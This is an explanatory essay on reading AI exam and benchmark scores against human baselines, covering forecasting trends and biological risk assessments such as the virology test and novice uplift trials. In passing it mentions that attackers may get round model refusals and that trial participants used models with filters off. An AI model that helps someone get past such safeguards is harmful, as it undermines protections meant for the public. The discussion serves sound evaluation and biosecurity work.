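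Other products did worse on the same exam. The free version of ChatGPT got all the English questions right but only 32 of the 46 in mathematics, mostly because it left 12 answers unconfirmed. The free version of Perplexity got 71 of the 74 questions right and skipped two because it couldn't read a chart and a graph in the uploaded files. Jung says the test was not a controlled ranking, since settings and tools differed. A forecaster who noted only that "AI" took the exam in 2026 could record a mathematics score of either 70% or 100%, depending on the product.

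Harder tests only postpone the point at which scores approach the maximum. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many academic fields, and the best model scored 8% in the 2025 paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced it. The top models reached about 50% by April 2026, according to Corsummit's summary of Stanford's AI Index. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026. The 8% was scored without tools, so some of the rise comes from a change in test conditions. Even so, a test designed to stay difficult lost most of its room for improvement in under two years.

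### Scales that extend beyond one exam

Forecasters who want a longer trend combine many tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows an S-shaped curve:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

Here *C* is the model's ability, *D* is the test's difficulty and *α* determines how quickly scores rise with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the model scores 50%. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the scores. Scores from models that took both an easy test and a hard one place the two tests on the same scale, so forecasters can compare models that never took the same test.

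On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. On an invented test with a difficulty of 2 and an *α* of 4, a model with an ability of 1.5 would score 12%. If its ability rose by 0.55 a year, it would score 55%, 92% and 99% over the next three years. Steady improvement would look like a breakthrough followed by stagnation, as it did with percentiles.

The formula also suggests a better way to extrapolate scores on a single test. If ability rises steadily, the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) grow by a constant factor. On Humanity's Last Exam, the top score rose by about 2.8 percentage points a month from January 2025 to April 2026 and by about 3.5 a month from then to November. Over the same periods, the odds grew by about 18% and 16% a month. Extending the 3.5-point monthly rise for another year gives an impossible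 score of 116%, while extending the 16% monthly growth in odds gives about 94%. Flawed questions could keep scores below that level, and because the tools changed, this is more a demonstration of the method than a forecast.

Ho and colleagues checked whether their scale would have worked for forecasting. A straight line fitted to the data available in September 2024 slightly underestimated AI capability over the following year. They chose that date as a hard case because the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were about to appear.

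The scale's main weakness is that it gives each model a single number for ability. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding test and worse on one that used images, so a forecast for a particular exam could be wrong even if the forecast of general ability was right. The difficulty estimates for the newest tests are also uncertain, and probably too high, because few models have scored well on them.

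Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 scores 126 on it, GPT-5 scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

This index can roughly convert the bar exam revision into months of AI progress. GPT-3.5 scores about 113, about 13 points below GPT-4, and two fifths of that gap is a little over 5 points. If bar exam scores rise in proportion to the index, the revision equals about 11 months of progress at 6 points a year, or about 5 months at 14 points a year. The actual delay was longer, since no model scored 5 points above GPT-4 until OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini in September 2024, 18 months after GPT-4. None of these figures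 is exact, because Epoch AI's margins of error for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are about as large as the 5 points.

The 18 months show how badly the assumption that later gains will be similar can fail, and it can also fail in the other direction. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress on the index became 90% faster in April 2024. A revision that would have delayed a forecast by 18 months in 2023 would delay it by only a few months at the recent pace.

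Another measure uses human working time instead of an exam. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of the time horizon, as Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* does, because progress then follows a nearly straight line. Time horizons have no natural maximum, but METR needs enough long tasks to measure them. According to Globaia, the longest time horizon was about 17 hours in April 2026, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable.

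Time horizons also depend on the version of the test. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven models that METR had measured on both an old and a new set of tasks. When the time horizon doubled on the old version, it grew by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. If the time horizon doubled every six months on the old version, it would double every five months on the new one for the same models. With only seven models, the true factor could be between 2.0 and 2.6. Forecasters should therefore name the test version and not combine results from two versions in one trend line.

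None of these scales gives a percentile among people. To get one, a forecaster has to predict the model's ability, work out the exam score it implies, and find where that score falls among a named group of exam takers. Each step adds error, so it is often better to stop at the exam score.

### How past forecasts turned out

Most of the forecasts with a published result predicted slower progress than occurred. If headline claims tend to be too high, forecasts that relied on them might be expected to predict progress that was too fast.

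Bommarito and Katz made one of the better forecasts in December 2022, when they tested GPT-3.5 on the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. Katz and colleagues quote their conclusion that a passing performance could "occur within the next 0–18 months". A model passed about three months later. The forecast relied on the rise in accuracy from one model to the next and concerned a pass mark, so the later dispute over percentiles doesn't affect it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In January, ChatGPT Failed The Bar* (2023), a post on a law professors' blog, noted that the low end of the range had proved accurate, but it also repeated the inflated claim that GPT-4 would rank in the 90th percentile of bar takers "nationwide".

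Forecasts were much less accurate for two well-known tests. In August 2021, the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt paid for a contest on Hypermind, a platform that rewards people for accurate forecasts. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the forecasts with the best results on 30 June 2022. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the forecast was 12.7% and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a test of 57 academic and professional subjects, the forecast was 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Progress was also somewhat faster than expected on a video recognition test, but slower than expected on recognizing deliberately altered images.

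Google published the MATH result, from its Minerva model, on the day of the deadline. The previous best score was about 7%, so the forecast of 12.7% would have looked too optimistic if the paper had appeared a day later. A forecast for a single date can therefore be a poor test of whether someone understands the trend.

The next year's results were more mixed. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) reports that the best MATH score by June 2023 was 69.6%, within the range Hypermind's forecasters expected. On MMLU, GPT-4's 86.4% was far above their range. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that combines predictions from its users, were close on both tests, as were Steinhardt's own.

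In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants, some of them experts and some "superforecasters", people with strong records on earlier questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
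| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The olympiad result doesn't depend on OpenAI's choice of graders, because the olympiad's own coordinators marked Google DeepMind's proofs. The forecasters who underestimated AI progress were too optimistic about climate technology, so general caution about new technology doesn't explain their errors on AI.

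The 2025 medals didn't settle Metaculus' math olympiad questions, because the systems that reached gold that July were neither open-source nor yet available to the public. In October 2024, the median forecast in Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* was July 2026. In early July 2025, the forecast for a publicly available language model was 10 January 2026, in a related question listed under Metaculus' *In what year will the XTX AI International Math Olympiad main prize be won* (2023). qumeric (2022) asked a simpler question about the informatics olympiad on the same site, in *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*. Forecasters expected gold in late November 2025, but the question was settled almost ten months earlier.

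More recent forecasts have been closer to the actual results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey of 421 people, most of whom expected rapid progress.

| Test | Score at the time | Median forecast for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
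| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |

Together these make 19 settled forecasts by groups or teams, counting the Hypermind and Metaculus forecasts for 2023 separately. Eleven were too slow, six were about right and two were too fast. The errors are not independent, because eight of the 19 forecasts concern MATH or MMLU. Most of the largest misses date from 2021 and 2022, so a forecaster who now speeds up every forecast to compensate may be correcting a mistake that others have already stopped making. But forecasts may still be too slow. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that its author's January 2026 prediction of the length of software tasks models could complete that year already looked too low by early March.

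GPT-4's launch included a bar exam percentile that was far too high and an MMLU score that exceeded the Hypermind forecast by a wide margin. Martínez's revision of the percentile was a good reason to lower estimates of GPT-4's legal ability in 2023, but not to expect slower progress in general. Forecasts were already too slow, and anyone who lowered them because of the revision would have made them less accurate.

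### Which claims get checked

The known revisions also don't show how inflated a typical headline claim is, because critics don't choose claims at random. Martínez began with the bar exam partly because its gain of 80 percentile points was much larger than the gain on any other test. The gain stood out partly because it was measured in percentiles. A rise from the 10th percentile to the 90th is 2.6 standard deviations. GPT-4's rise on the biology olympiad semifinal, from about the 32nd percentile to at least the 99th, is about 2.8, but nobody published a re-evaluation of that result.

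For example, suppose developers publish 40 exam percentiles, of which 20 are ten points too high and 20 are ten points too low. Critics check the 12 that look most surprising, and ten of those are too high. Correcting the 12 lowers them by almost seven points on average, even though the errors across all 40 average out to zero.

Low claims attract less attention. Few people have a reason to check whether GPT-4 deserved better than the 6th to 12th percentile on the AMC 10. Upward revisions can also go unnoticed. GPT-4's LSAT percentile was higher in OpenAI's contamination check, and its multiple-choice percentile was higher with Martínez's worked examples. His successful replication of the multiple-choice score was also unlikely to make headlines.

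Developers have a motive to publish flattering numbers, so claims may well be too high on average, but we can't tell from the existing revisions by how much. The forecasting record is better evidence in this respect, because the organisers of the contests and surveys chose their questions before anyone knew the answers. A comparable study of exam claims would draw perhaps 30 at random from developers' announcements and check all of them. If the revisions had a standard deviation of 20 percentile points, their average would have a standard error of about 4 points. Until someone does this, a forecaster should check each important claim instead of applying the same correction to all of them.

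### Writing a question that can be settled

When a forecasting question doesn't specify the test conditions, people can disagree about which score counts. After the 2023 deadline for MATH, a commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that GPT-4 had reached 84.3% when it could run code, and that the text of the Metaculus question didn't rule this out. Another commenter replied that the questions assumed no calculator, as in the contests the problems came from. If that result had appeared before the deadline, forecasters could have disagreed about whether the answer was 70% or 84%.

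Costa recommends specifying who is in the human baseline and how expert they are, and giving them the same tools and time as the model. For a forecast about the bar exam, the written half is the practical choice because states publish the essays and practical tasks after each exam. Mixing the model's answers with real candidates' scripts avoids the need for a separate score distribution. With 200 scripts, a percentile near 50 has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

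A forecaster could then give a median and an 80% range for the model's average mark, out of 6, on the written half of the July 2027 Uniform Bar Exam.

- Model: the version with the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index among those the public can use on 1 July 2027.
- Questions: the six essays and two practical tasks that candidates first see in July 2027, each given to the model in full and in its original wording.
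- Attempts: one answer to each question, within the candidates' time limits and without web search or other outside tools, using a prompt that the testers fixed in advance on the February 2027 questions.
- Graders: two people who graded that sitting for a named state, chosen by someone other than the developer, who mark every script independently without knowing who wrote it.
- Comparison group: 200 first-time takers from the same state and sitting, drawn at random, with typed scripts.
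- Result: the model's average mark, followed by the percentage of the 200 people with a lower average and the percentage who tied.
- Deadline: 31 December 2027, after which the question is void if nobody has run a test that meets these conditions.

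## Using human comparisons in risk assessment

A wrong percentile can do more harm in a risk assessment than in a forecast, because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too little protection or to block useful research needlessly. The best-known claim of this kind, from early 2025, is that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions about laboratory work in their own specialties.

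### How a test score leads to safeguards

AI companies test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) explain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that these tests are central to the companies' safety policies, their commitments to the White House and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies publish the results in model reports or system cards, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute also publish results.

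A model's score of 40% on such a test is hard to interpret without knowing how people do. If experts score 22%, the model may be giving advice that a novice could otherwise get only from an expert, but if they score 90%, it is probably a poor adviser.

Anthropic sets two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In 2026 the company judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It released Claude Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it was already using.

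For the CB-1 threshold, testers need to know how much better people with basic training do with the model than without it. For CB-2, they need to compare the model with a few outstanding specialists, because beating the average virologist is weak evidence that a model has reached that threshold. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, notes that Anthropic already treats several of its models as having reached CB-1, the lower threshold. The company therefore focuses its assessment on whether a model can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work.

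Percentiles still appear in these assessments. *Section 2*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's average performance on one biological design task exceeded the 75th percentile of the top US job market for specialists in machine learning and biology. That group is highly selected, like the semifinalists in the biology olympiad, so exceeding its 75th percentile is far more impressive than exceeding the 75th percentile of all biologists. But the digest also says that the model only nearly matched the leading experts. How close such a result comes to CB-2 depends on whether "rare expert" means someone in the top quarter of this group or one of its very best members.

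A high risk rating doesn't necessarily prevent a model's release. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, and released the model the same day.

### What the virologists were asked to do

Götting and colleagues (2025) introduced the Virology Capabilities Test, in which test takers work out what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. Many questions include an image. *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, a newsletter article from the Center for AI Safety, which helped develop the test, describes 322 questions that virologists with doctorates wrote and checked. They designed the questions so that the answers would be hard to find with a web search.

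AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says that 57 expert virologists helped develop the test. The comparison group may have been a different size, since writing questions and answering them are separate jobs.

The researchers compared each virologist with o3 on questions from that person's own areas of expertise. No virologist works with every technique, so a single exam for all of them would have measured breadth more than expertise. o3 did better in 94% of the comparisons. Its accuracy on the whole test was 43.8%, and the experts averaged 22.1%.

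*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts had not seen the questions before and had 15 to 30 minutes for each. They could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Several of the test's makers co-wrote the study.

### How the 94% stands up to the earlier checks

The comparison group is the strongest part of the claim about o3. GPT-4's 90th percentile on the bar exam was measured against a group made up mostly of people who had already failed, whereas o3 was compared with qualified specialists answering questions on their own subjects. However, the ban on asking colleagues makes the experts look weaker than they would be at work, where a virologist with a failed experiment would probably ask for help.

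Leaked answers are also an unlikely explanation, because the test's answers are not public.

Errors in the answer key may explain part of the experts' low average, since specialists can disagree about the best way to fix an experiment. But o3 agreed with the key twice as often as the experts did, which it could not have done if the key were mostly arbitrary, unless it had seen the answers.

The marking rule better explains the low scores. Each question has four to ten statements, and a test taker gets the mark only by identifying every correct statement and no others. If someone judges each statement independently and is correct with probability *p*, the chance of getting a question with *k* statements right is *p*<sup>*k*</sup>. With five statements, an expert who judges about 74% of the statements correctly would score 22%, and a model that judges about 85% correctly would score 44%. The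 model is still clearly better, but "twice as accurate" partly reflects the marking rule.

The 94% also depends on how many questions each expert answered. Suppose every expert's true accuracy is 22% and the model's is 44%. On a short set, some experts will beat the model by luck. The table shows the share of experts the model would outscore, counting a tie as half a win.

| Questions per expert | Share of experts the model would outscore |
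|---|---|
| 10 | about 86% |
| 20 | about 94% |
| 50 | about 99% |

The model's rank among the experts rises from the 86th percentile to the 99th even though nobody's ability has changed. The Center for AI Safety's article omits the number of virologists compared and the number of questions each answered, both of which are needed to interpret the 94%. The two accuracy figures are easier to interpret, and they also support the conclusion that o3 was better than most specialists on this kind of question.

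### Different versions of the same test

Developers have run the virology test in several ways, and some of their comparisons with people are unfair. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) reviewed the reports for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI used an easier format with a single correct choice. o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on it, so there seemed to be no progress. When SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that led the work on the test, used the harder format, o1 scored 35% and o3 44%.

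Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models but gave no human scores. Reed and colleagues added them and found that Gemini beat experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. Their corrected chart, as they acknowledge in a note, compares the experts' virology score on the harder format with Gemini's score on the easier one. o3 scored about 15 points lower on the harder format, so the chart could greatly overstate Gemini's lead over the virologists.

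Some developers leave out the questions with images. Justen (2025), in *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, tested 27 models and found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the text questions alone. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) also covers only text questions, 107 of the 279 in the version it used. It gives the experts' score on those questions, 21.1%, and warns readers not to treat its results as scores on the whole test. It also states that the test measures knowledge, not the ability to carry out an attack. This is a good way to report a partial test, because it at least compares the model and the experts on the same questions.

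The gap between models and experts has kept growing. *Section 2* reports a score of 57.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, against an expert average of 22.1%. No reasonable correction to the human score would put the experts ahead. Exam scores alone can't show what this lead means for someone who wants to do the work, which is the more important uncertainty.

### Novices with AI at a computer

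Zhang and colleagues gave the virology test to people with little or no biology training, sometimes with access to AI models and sometimes with only the internet. The participants scored 5.1% with only the internet, about what guessing would produce on questions with four or five statements. With AI, they scored 27.7%, above the experts' 22.2%.

That result comes from ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, who alternated between the two conditions over two months. Another 47 people with technical training did longer tasks, usually one each. Overall, novices with AI did better on seven of the eight sets of tasks. The exception was a task for which everyone received the key research paper, so novices without AI didn't have to find it.

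According to the study's abstract, novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate". That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, or about three and a half times. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review published in September, repeats the 4.16 as a ratio of accuracies. The difference is modest, but it shows how quickly a technical figure can become a stronger claim, as the footnote about GPT-4's bar exam result did.

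The novices often did worse than the models working alone. They had access to o3, so they could have scored about 44% on the virology test by submitting its answers unchanged. In the British medical trial, too, people using chatbots did much worse than the chatbots alone. Even so, the novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four sets of tasks that had expert scores.

### Novices with AI in a laboratory

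Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to AI models as well as the internet. The developers' safety filters on the models were off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, and nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

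The main outcome was completing a sequence of three core tasks.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed the core sequence | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the most manageable core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

So few people finished the full sequence that we can't learn much from the comparison about whether AI helps people finish it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The 95% range for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

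Other results suggest that AI helped a little. Participants with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned one.

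The researchers offer two main explanations for the gap between test scores and laboratory results. The test questions are written in experts' language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The novices may also have used the models badly, since 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, probably because videos show how to do hands-on work.

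Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would succeed. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much AI would help them. Forecasters had mostly underestimated how fast AI test scores would rise, but they can still overestimate what a model's users will achieve, so it would be a mistake to correct every AI forecast upwards.

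Neither trial shows how high the risk is now. The laboratory participants used models from mid-2025, and several much stronger generations have followed. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, especially since later users may have better tools. But the laboratory trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would also have to do.

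Even a large effect in a trial would not mean an equal increase in danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial showed a fivefold improvement, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. This is an opinion about a hypothetical result, but it gives developers a rough idea of how much improvement should alarm them.

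### What a report should say about the people

Readers can't judge a claim that a model is "better than experts" without knowing who the experts were. McCaslin and colleagues, citing a 2025 position paper on human baselines by Wei, Paskov and others, warn that model reports may describe a score as above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were.

Their proposed standard, STREAM, has 28 requirements for reporting chemical and biological tests. For a human baseline, a report should give:

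- the number of people, their qualifications and how the testers recruited them;
- their scores, and any differences between their test and the model's;
- the conditions they worked under, such as time, resources and incentives.

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and offer another comparison. McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and other organisations. It covers only how well a test is reported, so a report can meet all its requirements and still describe a bad test.

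*ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of computer-based biology tasks, is a good example of how to describe the people a model is compared with. Its experts had a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work and at least two years of programming in Python. The researchers checked their CVs and gave them up to five hours and $200 for each task. To check that nobody used AI, the researchers took screenshots and compared the experts' work with answers from AI models. These details also let readers spot a weakness. Experts received the $200 for finishing a task regardless of how well they did it, so some may not have tried as hard as they would at work.

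Developers' reports from spring 2025 were much less complete. Reed and colleagues compared three of them with STREAM, which did not exist when the companies wrote them.

| Model report | Requirements at least partly met, for the best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some requirements did not apply to every test. Of the 23 requirements that Reed and colleagues examined overall, 16 were each partly met by at least one report, so the companies could improve considerably by copying one another. No report gave full details of the prompts and tools used or specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion about the model. Reed and colleagues picked companies that already published more than most, so the typical report was probably worse. All three researchers helped write STREAM,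 but they showed their assessments to the companies and considered any objections before publishing.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found similar problems more widely when it scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40. It fell partly because the index added new questions and companies, but every company whose change it lists also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral. Companies published many test results but often said little about their methods. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so outsiders still can't rule out contamination, as OpenAI tried to do for GPT-4's exams.

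Developers can legitimately keep some details secret, because published questions can end up in training data and dangerous ones could help an attacker. Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that publishing the questions makes a test less useful, while publishing the procedures makes it more trustworthy. Information about the human experts is almost always procedural. For example, disclosing that 40 virologists each had 30 minutes would not help anyone build a weapon or memorize the test.

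### Which mistakes matter for which decision

Developers may cite a low test score as evidence that a model is safe enough to release without extra protection, or treat a high score as a reason to add protection. A mistake that is harmless for one of these uses can be serious for the other.

| Flaw in the comparison | Effect on the model's apparent rank | Decision it can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| The experts were rushed or poorly motivated | too high | adding safeguards |
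| The model took an easier version than the experts | too high | adding safeguards |
| The model had seen the questions | too high | adding safeguards |
| The testers counted refusals as wrong answers | too low | ruling out a risk |
| The model had poor prompts or no tools | too low | ruling out a risk |
| The experts were better than an attacker would need to be | too low | ruling out a risk |

A developer's case for ruling out a risk is stronger if the model scores below experts despite flaws in the test that raise its rank. A model that does worse than experts on an easy test, whose questions it may have seen, would probably do even worse on a harder test with new questions. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a score below 60%, the level of an undergraduate science student, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills, because the multiple-choice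 test is easier than real laboratory work. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has those skills, and would call for more testing.

A test that scores refusals as failures can make a dangerous model look safe, because the model may be able to answer well and an attacker may find a way around the refusal. Zhang and colleagues gave models zero for each refusal on one of their tests. *ABC-Bench* corrects its scores for refusals and marks results as unreliable if a model refused at least half the time. The *ABC-Bench* method is safer for ruling out a risk. Giving a zero is reasonable only for estimating how much help an ordinary user would get, and only if the safeguards work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign of having trouble getting past the safeguards.

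A low score is often more useful than a high one. Suppose 20 of 100 models have a dangerous capability. On a test that is easier than the real task, 19 of those 20 beat the experts, but so do 48 of the 80 harmless ones. Beating the experts therefore raises the probability that a model has the capability only from 20% to about 28%, while failing to beat them lowers it to about 3%.

- Of the 67 models that beat the experts, 19 are dangerous, or 28%.
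- Of the 33 that don't, one is dangerous, or 3%.

Beating the experts raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 28%, while losing to them lowers it to 3%. If careless prompting makes six dangerous models lose instead of one, 6 of the 38 losing models, or 16%, would be dangerous, and the developer would release them as safe.

Leaked questions distort the test in the other direction by inflating scores. If leaks let 72 of the harmless models beat the experts instead of 48, only 19 of the 91 winners, or 21%, are dangerous, and the developer learns almost nothing from a high score.

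Whether these errors change a decision depends on how the cost of safeguards compares with the harm they would prevent. If the harm from an unprotected dangerous model is 20 times the cost of effective safeguards, they are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. The developer should then have them in place before the test, and only a low score could justify removing them. If the harm is four times the cost, the safeguards are worthwhile above 25%, and a high score would justify them on the sound test but not on the leaked one.

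Tests like the virology test have become less useful as models have improved. In an article published by METR (2026), one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial points out that companies could once help rule out biological risk by showing that models did worse than experts. Most models now do better, so these tests rarely provide that reassurance. Evaluators can still use them to compare how much models know, until scores approach the maximum.

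An inflated rank can also cause harm when people rely on the model. For someone deciding whether to rely on it, the dangerous errors are those that make it look too good. In the laboratory trial, participants with AI asked for their first materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. A scientist who trusts a model because it beats 94% of virologists could waste time in the same way, or overlook a safety problem.

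### Acting on imperfect scores

The main argument for acting early is that trials and safeguards both take time. According to METR's article, four new leading models came out during the laboratory trial, and filters against dangerous requests probably take months to build. If a developer waits for a trial to prove a serious effect, the model may already have been in use for most of a year. The harm from a single successful attack could also be enormous and permanent, whereas a company can loosen a filter that turns out to be unnecessary. Some developers have already acted on test scores. For example, xAI added safeguards because of the virology test, according to the Center for AI Safety.

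Acting on a score also has drawbacks. Filters sometimes block legitimate scientific questions, and the researchers who lose access may be working on vaccines or treatments. Sceptics can also fairly point to the laboratory trial, in which mid-2025 models that beat most virologists on written tests did not clearly help novices finish the work. If companies impose strict limits after every high score and no harm follows, people may stop taking the warnings seriously. And if nearly every new model passes a test, a developer can't use it to decide which models need the strictest protection.

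The case for early action is stronger when the safeguards impose little burden and are easy to reverse. A high score on a flawed test is enough reason to start building filters, monitor use more closely and pay for a better study. It is not enough to show that novices can now make a weapon, and a developer that claims otherwise is making the same mistake as someone who took GPT-4's bar exam score as proof that it could practise law. More burdensome restrictions, such as denying a model to most biologists, should depend on evidence that the model helps people do the dangerous work, not just answer questions about it.

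Better studies are affordable. METR's article puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the virology test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. It proposes running such trials about twice a year to check what the quicker tests mean. Future trials will need more participants or easier intermediate goals, since 153 people were too few when only nine finished. They should also include people with some training, who may gain more from a model than beginners and are closer to succeeding without one.

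A developer should need stronger evidence to remove safeguards than to add them. A low score should count as evidence for removing them only if the testers used good prompts and tools, corrected for refusals and compared the model with people no more skilled than the threat requires. One trial with a weak result is not enough, particularly if the trial had little chance of detecting a real effect. The standard should be highest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, the files that let anyone run and modify it, because the developer can't recall them if a later trial shows that the first assessment was wrong.
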